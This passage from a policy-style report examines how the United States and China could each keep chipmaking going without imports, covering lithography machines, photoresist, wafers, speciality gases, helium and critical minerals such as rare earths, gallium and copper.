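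The US government already forbids American toolmakers to service China's advanced plants. Those plants still run, which suggests that a plant can sometimes keep operating without a toolmaker's support. But they could turn to Japanese suppliers and middlemen, who would be unavailable in a complete cut-off, and scanners are harder to maintain than most other tools. BusinessLive (2024) reported that there were no known alternatives to ASML's specialised lenses and lasers, and that nobody had ever tried to run one of its advanced machines without the company's help.

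Stripping some machines to repair others would slow the decline. Suppose a fifth of the scanners fail each year because foreign parts are unavailable, and engineers can make one working scanner out of every two broken ones. The fleet then shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about six and a half years. An ordinary economy could tolerate that because it would have time to develop replacements, but in a growth explosion, demand for chips could have doubled several times by then.

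American plants would face a milder form of the same problem with their ASML and Tokyo Electron machines. ASML has a large American workforce and makes light sources for EUV and DUV machines in San Diego. The United States could therefore repair some of the parts that wear out fastest, but it could not replace a damaged Zeiss mirror.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress since April 2026, would subject China to part of this test. It would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, end the servicing of controlled machines already in advanced Chinese plants, and name SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei as restricted companies. The Netherlands still lets ASML sell less advanced immersion machines to parts of the Chinese market and service the ones it has sold, as van Gerven explains in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export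 curbs* (2026).

The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States could impose its own rules on their companies, on the grounds that their machines contain American technology. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. China could respond by withholding tungsten, magnets and other materials that toolmakers need.

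The bill was not law as of 8 December 2026. Its supporters have tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports limits on chip technology for China, said the proposal was too broad and might be left out of the final text, as IO+ reports in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the proposal.

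Even if Congress passes the bill, it may be weaker in practice than on paper. ChinaTalk notes that the wording leaves it unclear whether independent suppliers could still deliver replacement lasers, and expects the administration to enforce no more than it must. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's support would also affect other countries, because lower production at CXMT and YMTC would push up memory prices worldwide during a shortage.

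### One missing machine or several weak ones

A poor inspection tool or a slow etcher lowers a plant's yield or speed, and the plant can partly compensate by using more machines and wasting more wafers. If five types of tool each reduce a plant's output of good chips by 10%, it still makes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what it could, but without a scanner it makes none. The American gap is therefore more serious than a count of tool types would suggest.

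Losing access to new EUV machines would affect the United States slowly, because it already has some in Arizona and Oregon. A 4nm-class wafer needs EUV for only a dozen or so of its layers, so a handful of machines can serve a plant the size of TSMC's first in Phoenix. American plants could keep producing advanced chips for as long as their machines lasted, but they could not expand much. Fitting every EUV machine with the new 1,000-watt source might raise output by half, if the necessary German parts were already in the country. With demand doubling every year, that increase would cover about seven months of growth.

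China is weak in more types of tool than the United States, and if completely cut off, it too could not make new scanners until it had replaced the Japanese parts. But it has a production line for immersion machines, customers testing them, and a tool industry that is improving quickly in most other areas. It is therefore closer to equipping a whole plant by itself, at least for 28nm and older chips.

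The United States might do better to start with immersion DUV scanners than with EUV. It already makes the lasers for immersion DUV scanners and leads in most of the other tools a 7nm plant would need. However, no American company is building these scanners for volume production, because chipmakers in the United States can still buy better ones from ASML.

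## Who can supply the chemicals, gases and wafers for chipmaking?

A fully equipped chip plant can still stop if its deliveries of materials stop. It constantly uses up blank wafers, light-sensitive resist, acids and dozens of gases, and packaging plants also need insulating film and glass cloth. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) values the world market for these materials at $73.2 billion. Japanese companies have long led this market, and both the United States and China depend on them for most of the materials that are hardest to make. The United States has the advantage in helium and high-purity quartz, both of which China imports.

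### Why a plant can't simply change supplier

The basic chemistry is often well known. Many countries make hydrofluoric acid, which etches silicon oxide, but a modern chip plant needs acid with no more than a few parts per trillion of most metals. Few factories can purify the acid to that level and keep it clean during bottling and delivery.

Slight contamination ruins a much larger share of AI processors than of small chips, because AI processors have larger dies. If a dirtier chemical adds 0.05 defects per square centimetre of wafer, the yield formula *y* = *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is die area and *D* is defect density, implies that a manufacturer loses about 6% of its good dies for a phone processor of 1.3 square centimetres and 28% for a Huawei Ascend die of 6.65 square centimetres. In early 2019 TSMC scrapped a large number of wafers because one batch of photoresist contained an unwanted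 polymer, and it estimated the quarter's lost revenue at about $550 million.

Chipmakers therefore qualify each material before relying on it. They run it through the production line, measure yield and reliability, adjust the process and run it again. Some suppliers never pass. Three companies in the United States make polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar cells. The US Geological Survey, or USGS (2026), reports that the operator of a fourth American plant gave up after failing to meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume.

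The table gives a rough view of coverage. "Little" means less than about 15% of a country's needs, and "part" means more than that but well short of all. Few companies publish their output by grade, so several entries are judgements.

| Input | Main foreign supplier | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers (300mm) | Japan | Part | Part |
| EUV photoresist | Japan | Little | None in volume |
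| ArF photoresist | Japan | Part | Little |
| Older photoresists | Japan | Part | Part |
| Mask blanks | Japan | Little | Little |
| Etching acids | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | Part | Most, for older chips |
| Neon | China, Ukraine, Russia | Part | Probably all |
| Helium | Qatar and Russia, for China | All | Little |
| High-purity quartz | United States, for China | All | Part |
| Insulating film for substrates | Japan | Little | Little |
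| Low-expansion glass cloth | Japan | Little | Part |

### How photoresist works

Photoresist turns a pattern of light into a stencil. In most modern resists, light from the scanner releases acid from molecules called photoacid generators. When the plant bakes the wafer, the acid makes the polymer around it soluble, and a developer liquid then washes away the exposed areas. The remaining resist protects the layer below it while a tool etches away the uncovered parts of that layer.

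Each acid molecule sets off many reactions, so a weak exposure is enough. This matters most for EUV because an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon (193/13.5), so the same dose of energy contains only a fourteenth as many photons. But the acid drifts sideways during baking and blurs the finest lines. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* describes an alternative made from tin oxide, which absorbs EUV light about five times as well and works without acid.

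Kodak developed the first photoresists in the United States in the 1950s, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) was the first Japanese company to enter the field, in 1962, according to Mizuho Bank. Japanese companies now have about 80% of the photoresist market. Three of them, JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make nearly 85% of EUV resist according to Tom's Hardware, or about 90% according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today.

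The United States still makes some resist. MarketPublishers lists the American company Qnity, formerly DuPont's electronics business, among the world's main producers, and several Japanese companies have plants in the country. The tin-oxide resist is also an American invention. JSR acquired it by buying the Oregon company Inpria for $514 million in 2021, but built the first production-scale plant in South Korea. If supplies were cut off, the United States would have many of the people who know how to make this resist but no large factory for it.

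Resist makers name their other products after the light that exposes them. The oldest, g-line and i-line, print coarse features on power chips and sensors. KrF resist prints finer ones, including many layers of flash memory, and ArF resist covers nodes from about 65nm down to SMIC's 7nm. Estimates of China's home supply disagree for the simpler types:

- **g-line and i-line.** Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026) gives Chinese suppliers over 30% of the home market. 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary that leans on unverified posts, gives them over 60%, but only 20–25% on the 300mm wafers that modern plants use.
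- **KrF.** Huxiu puts the share above 15% in 2025, and 愛傳媒 puts it below 5%.
- **ArF and EUV.** Tom's Hardware puts Chinese supply below 5%. Several Chinese companies now deliver some ArF resist, but none sells EUV resist in volume.

Some Chinese-made resist also depends on imported ingredients. Beijing Kehua makes its own resins for KrF resist, but according to 愛傳媒, Chinese producers of ArF resist still import the acrylic resins and the best photoacids.

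### What a plant loses without resist

Every patterned layer needs photoresist, so a plant that runs out of one type stops making every chip that uses it. Stockpiling helps very little. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that high-end resists last only three to six months. The same article reports that a pause in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by around 20%.

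Replacing a supplier takes years. Each new node requires hundreds of test cycles between the resist maker and the foundry, and Tom's Hardware describes customer qualification as a multi-year process. Running 200 week-long test cycles one after another would take nearly four years. Engineers can run some in parallel, and a supplier near the foundry saves a lot of time. JSR used to spend weeks per cycle shipping samples to and from TSMC, so it is building a plant in Taiwan that could open in 2028.

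In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japan continued to license shipments, so no South Korean chip plant had to close, but the government and the chipmakers began to build up domestic suppliers. Seven years later, Huxiu reports, South Korea has a complete supply chain for ArF resist but is still one or two generations behind Japan in EUV resist.

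China aims to make 40% of the photoresist it uses by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. Its overall share in 2024 was 10% by one estimate and 15% by another. Xuzhou B&C, a company backed by Huawei, said in 2024 that it had developed a resist for 14nm chips and would mass-produce advanced types within five years. Analysts consider that timeline optimistic.

A complete cut-off would therefore hit both countries' best chip plants within about six months. Each of SMIC's 7nm wafers needs around 40 exposures with ArF resist. China's government could reserve all Chinese-made ArF resist for AI processors, but output would still fall steeply, and yields would probably fall too. TSMC's first Phoenix plant needs EUV for only about a dozen layers, but it would still have to stop making Blackwell dies unless American engineers could get Inpria's resist or Lam Research's dry resist into production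 before the stocks expired.

### Did Japan stop selling resist to China?

Relations between Japan and China deteriorated in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Rumours soon spread that Japanese companies had stopped shipping resist to China. TrendForce found no official ban. Industry sources told it that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF resist capacity and had rationed supplies to its smaller Chinese customers.

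According to a more detailed rumour in the summer of 2026, the four leading Japanese makers had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist, and imports of chip-grade resist had fallen by 95% to 111 tonnes in the first quarter. Huxiu checked Chinese customs data and found more than 8,900 tonnes of resist imports from Japan between January and May, with no sharp fall in any month. 愛傳媒 gives 21,100 tonnes for the same period, but the two totals probably cover different customs categories.

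The rumour is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's figures. A 95% fall to 111 tonnes would remove about 2,100 tonnes in one quarter, which would be obvious in a quarterly total of about 5,100 tonnes. But a smaller stoppage could go unnoticed, because the customs data do not separate ArF from cheaper types. 愛傳媒 repeats a claim that new ArF orders have almost stopped, but neither the resist makers nor the Japanese government has confirmed it.

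Since 8 September 2026, China has required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin silicon films, to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China calls the measure a provisional response to dumping. Japan leads in the ultrapure grade that chip plants need, so China is either confident in its own producers or willing to let its chipmakers pay more.

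Neither Japan nor China can stop this trade without hurting itself. According to Huxiu, China accounts for more than a quarter of world demand for resist, and Japanese makers need their sales there to pay for research in a market worth only about $3.3 billion. Japan also needs Chinese minerals. In June 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

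### Wafers and masks

Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Most of the rest come from GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. GlobalWafers opened a large 300mm wafer plant in Sherman, Texas, in 2025. The United States also makes some of the world's best polysilicon, notably at Hemlock in Michigan. Chinese wafer makers such as Eswin and NSIG have expanded quickly and supply many of China's memory and legacy plants, but China still imports most of the flattest and cleanest wafers for advanced logic.

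The masks used in lithography start as blanks, which are almost perfectly flat plates with several coatings. An EUV blank is a mirror made of 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and a speck a few dozen nanometres wide can ruin the pattern. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV blanks. American and Chinese mask shops can write patterns onto blanks, but they import most of their advanced blanks.

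Running out of mask blanks would be less urgent than running out of resist, because a finished mask can print many thousands of wafers. A plant could keep making its existing chips for years, but it could not introduce new designs without new masks. The chip technology loop, in which AI improves each generation of chips, would stall first.

### Quartz from North Carolina

Wafer makers melt polysilicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400°C and slowly pull a single crystal out of the melt. BRG's *When the Chips Are Down* explains that impurities in the crucible can pass into the crystal, so the inner wall has to be extremely pure. The best raw material for the crucible wall comes from two deposits around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

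Project Blue's *China strategically lists HPQ ore as 174th mineral resource type* (2025) reports that Chinese crucible makers use Spruce Pine quartz for the inner layer of their crucibles. In April 2025, China announced that it had more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves. According to a USGS summary, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), early tests of the Chinese quartz reached 99.995% to 99.998% purity, or 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with less than 10 parts per million for Spruce Pine quartz.

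Losing American quartz would affect China, but not immediately. In June 2025 China had about four months' supply of imported quartz sand for solar crucibles, according to SMM's *Normal production and delivery of imported high-purity quartz sand for PV crucibles* (2025). Solar manufacturers use far more crucibles than chip wafer makers do, so the same stock would last the chip industry much longer. China could also use synthetic quartz, which is purer but expensive, if Chinese plants made enough of it.

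The United States also has less control over this quartz than the location of the mines suggests. Bring points out in *Silicon Security* that both companies that mine it are foreign-owned, and Goodin notes that at least one sends its product overseas for further processing. If trade were cut off, the United States would keep the mines but have to do all the processing at home.

### Acids and speciality gases

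China is comparatively strong in bulk chemicals. It has a large fluorine industry, and its companies make nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that cleans deposition tools, and hydrofluoric acid pure enough for many chip plants. American plants have fewer local suppliers of the purest acids. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in early 2025 that the company was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona because that cost less than buying it locally. The United States has a huge chemical industry and could purify more acid, but chipmakers would still have to qualify the new suppliers.

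DUV lasers run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Ukraine made about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 shut its main producers. Chipmakers coped by using their stocks, recycling gas and buying from China, where steelworks capture neon in their air-separation units.

The United States makes 110 million litres of neon a year, 48% of what it uses, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). Chip plants use only about 74 million litres, or 32% of the national total, so the country could supply them in full by diverting neon from lamp makers. Krypton and xenon, which the plants use in lasers and etching, are harder to supply domestically. American output would cover only about 11% of the krypton and 7% of the xenon that chip plants need. Both gases come from ordinary air, so the shortage is in the equipment to separate them.

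### The helium shortage of 2026

Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. In March 2026, attacks during the Iran war led Qatar to shut three helium plants, which cut world supply by about 30% (China Economic Review, *China bans helium exports amid global shortage*, 2026). Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

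Chipmakers coped with the helium shortage. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). SK Hynix said it had enough stock and other suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips in Minnesota, buys from three suppliers, one of which restricted its deliveries. As of November, eight months into the shortage, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant shutting down. Chip plants could probably outbid other buyers because helium adds little to the cost of a chip.

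The United States produces more helium than it uses, while China relies on imports. According to Goodin, the United States produced 81 million cubic metres in 2025 and used 51 million, so its output covered 159% of its use. China produced 3 million. *Helium squeeze* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that China imports more than 85% of its helium, which implies that it uses at least 20 million cubic metres. In July 2026, China banned helium exports to protect its own supply.

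China might still be able to keep its chip plants running without helium imports. Semiconductors, fibre optics and a few related uses account for 17% of American helium consumption. If the share is similar in China, these uses need about 3.4 million cubic metres a year, slightly more than the country produces. The government would have to divert nearly all the helium from hospitals, welders and rocket makers, and the plants would have no extra for growth unless they recycled it. In the United States, the same uses consume about 9 million cubic metres a year, so the chip industry could grow to about eight times its current size before it needed all the helium the country now produces.

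The American helium surplus depends on continuous production because the government sold its reserve in 2024. According to Marketplace, Wyoming supplies about 20% of the world's helium, or nearly half of American output. The Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026.

### Film and glass under the chip

A processor sits on a substrate, a circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. The substrate is built from layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. Almost all manufacturers use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by a Japanese food company. *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* (Li, 2026) describes the film as a new pressure point for China, but American packaging plants depend on it just as much. The core of the substrate contains glass cloth that barely expands when heated, which keeps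 the package from warping. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the best grade of this cloth.

Without these materials, neither country could package large AI processors in the usual way, even with plenty of good dies and memory. But replacing them should be easier than replacing EUV resist. The wires in a substrate are several micrometres wide, hundreds of times wider than the finest wires on a chip, so a cruder film would still produce some working substrates. China is better placed because it already makes substrates and glass cloth on a large scale, while the United States would have to build up production of both as well as the film.

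## Who can mine and refine the minerals?

China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to the International Energy Agency. However, it imports much of the ore. The United States mines a fair amount of ore but often has no plant that can refine it.

A mineral usually goes through three stages before a factory can use it. A mine digs up and concentrates the ore. A refinery separates and purifies the useful element. Another plant turns the metal or chemical into a part, such as a magnet or a glass fibre. A country without imports needs all three, so a mine adds nothing to its coverage unless a domestic refinery can process the ore.

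### What the United States imports

USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) reports US net import reliance for about 90 minerals, calculated as imports minus exports, as a share of what the country uses. Subtracting this figure from 100% gives a rough measure of how much of its own use the country covers. Reliance for refined copper is 57%, so the United States covers about 43%. For 54 minerals, the country imported more than half of what it used in 2025, and for 16 of those it imported everything it used.

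The table lists these figures alongside an estimate of how much of the ore China refines comes from its own mines. The Chinese entries for cobalt and copper are calculated from Akimitsu's production shares, and the rest are approximate.

| Mineral | Some uses in the stack | US net import reliance, 2025 | Chinese share of the ore China refines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power and radio chips, lasers | 100% | About a third |
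| Natural graphite | Batteries | 100% | Most |
| Platinum | Catalysts, glass-fibre nozzles | 89% | A few per cent |
| Cobalt | Batteries, hard alloys | 79% | Under 3% |
| Chromium | Stainless steel | 79% | Almost none |
| Rare earths | Magnets | 67% | Most, but about half for heavy ones |
| Refined copper | Cables, motors | 57% | Under 20% |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | Over 50% | Most |
| Tungsten | Cutting tools, chip wiring | Over 50% | Most |
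| Nickel | Stainless steel, turbine alloys | 41% | About 10% |
| Iron ore | Steel | Net exporter | About 20% |

The United States also depends on countries other than China for critical minerals. Of the 33 critical minerals for which it imported more than half of what it needed, Canada was a major source of 16 and China of 14. Losing all imports would therefore do far more harm than losing only those from China.

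The reliance figures can also understate what a country needs, because they cover only the minerals its factories use today. The leading use of rare earths is in catalysts in the United States, but in magnets worldwide. Americans use plenty of magnets, but most are imported inside finished goods, which the figures leave out.

Some of the gaps involve very little material. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and held roughly nine weeks' worth in stock. No American plant has produced new gallium since 1987. Most producers extract it from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. Even with perfect recovery, producing 19 tonnes would take 380,000 tonnes of bauxite. The United States imports more than three quarters of its bauxite because its own deposits contain too much silica. American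 zinc ores are a better prospect, since some contain as much gallium as bauxite. The Department of War is also paying for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste.

### From rare earths to motors

Rare earths are 17 metals, four of which matter most for magnets. The light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium provide most of a magnet's strength. Small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium keep the magnet from losing that strength in a hot motor.

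The metals are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. A refinery dissolves the concentrate in acid and passes the solution through hundreds of mixing tanks, each of which slightly increases the proportion of one element. The result is an oxide, which another plant turns into metal by running a current through molten salt. Magnet makers melt the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy into a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field and bake it into solid blocks. Motor makers fix the magnets to a rotor, which turns when the copper coils around it create a changing magnetic field.

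The United States is strongest at mining, the start of this chain. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) puts its mine output in 2025 at 51,000 tonnes, nearly twice the 27,000 tonnes of compounds and metals it used. But American refineries made only 8,900 tonnes of those compounds and metals. The country imported all of its heavy rare earths. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that at least five companies were developing plants to process them, but none had reached sustained commercial output.

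MP Materials runs the country's one large rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California, and is building up the later stages. SMM's *US MP Materials' 2025 Pr-Nd Production Doubles* (2026) reports that it made 2,599 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in 2025, twice as much as the year before, and produced its first magnets in Texas at the end of the year. The oxide is about 86% metal by weight, and these metals make up about 30% of a magnet. Ignoring losses, MP's oxide would therefore be enough for

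2,599 × 0.86 / 0.30 ≈ 7,400 tonnes of magnets

The US Department of Energy estimated in 2022 that the country had used about 16,000 tonnes of such magnets in 2020, including those inside imported products, and would need about 37,000 tonnes in 2030. MP's oxide could cover a fifth of the 2030 demand. The company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, or 27% of that demand, with a second plant due to open in 2028. Mountain Pass could support more than 10,000 tonnes, because MP currently turns only a third of the neodymium and praseodymium in its ore into separated oxide. These two metals make up roughly 16% of the rare earths in the ore, or about 8,000 tonnes a year.

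The heavy rare earths are a bigger problem. SMM's *US MP to Launch Dysprosium & Terbium Output by Mid-2026* (2025) describes a planned line that would produce more than 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, enough for all 10,000 tonnes of magnets. To get 200 tonnes from a year of Mountain Pass ore, these two metals would have to make up about 0.4% of its rare earths, but they make up well below 0.1%. The line would therefore need material MP has stockpiled from past years or ore from elsewhere, and only the stockpile would be available in a cut-off.

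Recycling can help a little. S&P Global reports that USA Rare Earth, another American company, made commercial-grade dysprosium oxide from magnet scrap in Colorado in July 2026. But Akimitsu notes that recyclers collect less than 5% of discarded magnets.

Engineers can also use less of these metals. Manufacturers have cut the rare earths in each product by nearly 30% since 2010, and the Department of Energy estimates that if the price doubled, the heavy rare earths in some magnets would fall by about 43%. Replacing rare-earth magnets is harder, because ferrite, the common alternative, has about a tenth of the magnetic strength. Pumps and conveyor belts can use heavier motors with ferrite magnets or no magnets, but the extra weight is a problem for a robot, which has to carry its motors in its joints.

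### From germanium to data centres

Data centres use glass fibre for most traffic that travels more than a short distance. Light stays in the fibre's core because the core bends it more strongly than the surrounding glass does. Manufacturers usually achieve this by adding germanium dioxide to the core. The core makes up only about 0.5% of the glass in a long-distance fibre.

The United States mines ore that contains germanium and makes optical fibre with the metal, but it produces no new refined germanium. According to the USGS, some of the concentrate from a zinc mine in Alaska goes to a refinery in Canada, which extracts the germanium. A plant in Quapaw, Oklahoma, makes germanium tetrachloride from imported and recycled material. Fibre makers such as Corning vaporise this liquid with a similar silicon compound and burn the mixture to form glass soot, which they melt into a rod and draw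 into fibre. A mine in Tennessee whose ore also contains germanium has been idle since November 2023, and the smelter it supplied made only a semi-finished product for export.

Losing the supply of germanium would probably not stop optical fibre production for long. Some undersea cables already use germanium-free fibres, which have a pure silica core surrounded by glass containing fluorine. These fibres cost more to make, but a country short of germanium could use them in its data centres too.

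The lasers and light detectors at the ends of an optical fibre are harder to do without. Many are made of indium phosphide, and USGS's *Indium* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase demand for it. The United States imports all of its indium. Zinc ores can contain indium, germanium and gallium, so one zinc refinery with the right extra equipment could reduce shortages of all three.

### What China's restrictions tested

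China's recent export restrictions are a partial test of how exposed the United States is. China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States for most of 2025, yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, to 25 tonnes, and their average price rose about 30%. China makes nearly all new gallium, so much of this metal probably came from China through other countries. Imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by more than half.

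In April 2025 China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Shortages followed within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. According to S&P Global, dysprosium cost $2,100 a kilogram in North America in July 2026, almost nine times the average export price in 2025.

In October 2025, China extended its controls to five more rare earths and to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. It suspended these additions for a year soon afterwards under a deal with the United States, along with its ban on gallium and germanium.

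Both suspensions were still in force in early December 2026 but were due to expire in January 2027. On 9 November China extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban now lasts until 27 January. China still forbids sales of such goods to American military users. The licensing rules of April 2025 also remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

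The restrictions raised prices sharply and stopped some production lines, but American buyers could usually find another seller. These effects therefore provide little evidence of how long those buyers could manage without any foreign sellers.

### The ore that China imports

China's own dependence on imports gets less attention, perhaps because the metals are more ordinary. China imports more than a billion tonnes of iron ore a year, mostly from Australia and Brazil, because its own ore is low-grade and expensive to mine. Its ports usually hold about six weeks' worth of imports.

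Losing imported iron ore would cause a severe slump in China, but the country would still make a lot of steel. Its blast furnaces produce roughly 850 million tonnes of iron a year. If domestic ore covers a fifth of that, China could still make 170 million tonnes, and scrap might add another 200 million. The total would be more than four times the 80 million tonnes of steel that the United States makes. China could divert this steel from apartment blocks and exports to factories. American steelmakers would have less to fear from a cut-off, because they rely mainly on scrap and the United States exports both scrap and iron ore.

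Copper is similar. China's refineries produced about 14 million tonnes in 2025, less than a fifth of it from Chinese mines. Benzinga's *Copper Crunch Shifts Downstream, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence that puts Chinese supply at 40% of demand and American supply at 146%. The American figure includes overseas supply, so it far overstates what the United States would have if that supply were cut off. China's 40% would still be around 6 million tonnes a year, about three times what the United States uses.

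The study also finds that the United States has a greater shortage of smelters and refineries than of copper. The country has only two primary smelters, which process mined copper. Both underwent maintenance in 2025, and national output of refined copper fell by about 9% (USGS's *Copper* (2026)).

China would have more trouble supplying itself with cobalt, chromium, nickel and platinum, because its mines could replace only a small part of its imports. It refines 79% of the world's cobalt but mines less than 2.4%. Most of its chromium and platinum comes from southern Africa, and most of its nickel from Indonesia and the Philippines. Manufacturers can make batteries without cobalt, but chemical plants need stainless steel, which contains chromium, and gas turbines need nickel alloys. The glass fibers for the cloth inside chip substrates are formed in platinum-rhodium nozzles, although manufacturers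 can melt down worn nozzles and reuse the metal.

The United States lacks most of the ores that China lacks, but it mines some nickel, platinum and palladium and recovers chromium from scrap steel. It therefore meets a slightly larger share of its own needs for these minerals than China does.

China's lead in gallium also depends partly on imports. Its alumina plants get about two thirds of their bauxite from abroad, mainly from Guinea. But even if its gallium output fell by two thirds, China would make about 300 tonnes a year, more than 15 times what the United States uses.

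The heavy rare earths are a less obvious weakness. Johnston estimates from Chinese import data that Myanmar mined 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, equal to only 8% of China's official output. But Myanmar's clay ore is unusually rich in dysprosium and terbium, and by most estimates it supplies about half the heavy rare earths China refines. China has similar clays in its southern provinces, where the government closed many mines because of pollution. It could reopen them if imports stopped.

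China's refineries could run for a long time on domestic ore for the minerals the country mines. At the 2025 rate of mining, its rare earth reserves would last about 160 years and its tungsten reserves about 37. If mining doubled every year, the rare earths would last a little over seven years and the tungsten about five. These are low estimates, because reserves include only ore that is worth mining at current prices, and higher prices or cheap machine labour would make poorer deposits worth mining too.

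### Could the United States rebuild refining?

Akimitsu argues that China dominates minerals mainly because of the industry it built, not its reserves. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated reserves, mining and refining are.

| Mineral | Reserves index | Mining index | Refining index | China's share of reserves | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | Under 9% | 48% |
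| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 32% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 1.3% | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 52% | 90% |

For each mineral, mining is more geographically concentrated than the deposits, and refining is more concentrated still. Akimitsu concludes that other countries could build their own refineries, since geology does not determine where refineries are located.

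The argument holds if countries can trade, but a country that is cut off can refine only its own ore. The United States could not use Brazil's graphite or Chile's copper. It could build refineries for its own rare earths, copper and germanium, but a cobalt refinery would soon run out of ore. For tungsten, it lacks mines rather than refineries. *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) lists seven American companies that can process concentrate or scrap, but nobody has mined tungsten commercially in the country since 2015, and a new mine can take more than a decade to open. China already has the refineries but lacks ore, a shortage it can't fix by building more plants.

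Cost is probably the smallest obstacle. Akimitsu explains that private companies hesitate to build refineries because a dominant rival can cut its prices until they fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. To protect MP Materials from this, the US government has guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. The average price in 2025 was $69. At that price and MP's 2025 output, the guarantee would cost about $107 million a year, a tiny fraction of what American companies spend on data centres. In a cut-off, MP would have no cheap imports to compete with and would not need the guarantee.

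Pollution is a more serious objection. Rare-earth refining produces large amounts of acidic and salty waste water, and many ores contain radioactive thorium. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after its waste-water pipeline had leaked repeatedly, and the mine closed four years later. Modern plants can treat and recycle their water, which raises their costs. A government in an emergency might also relax its rules, as China did for decades, but people who live near the plants would be exposed to the pollution.

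Skills may take the longest to rebuild, since Chinese engineers have spent decades learning to run these plants cheaply and at high purity. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 120 tonnes in 2021 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025, so companies can learn to separate light rare earths fairly quickly with enough money and a good mine. American progress on heavy rare earths and magnets has been slower. China's suspended export controls also cover processing equipment and technology, and if reinstated, they would make it harder for American companies to copy Chinese methods.

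The United States has plenty of raw material for silicon and graphite. Smelters make silicon from quartz, and manufacturers can make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining. Both processes need very hot furnaces that use a lot of electricity. Several Western silicon smelters closed when power prices rose, and new American furnaces would have to compete with data centres for electricity. China now makes more than 90% of battery-grade synthetic graphite.

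## Who can build and fuel the power supply?

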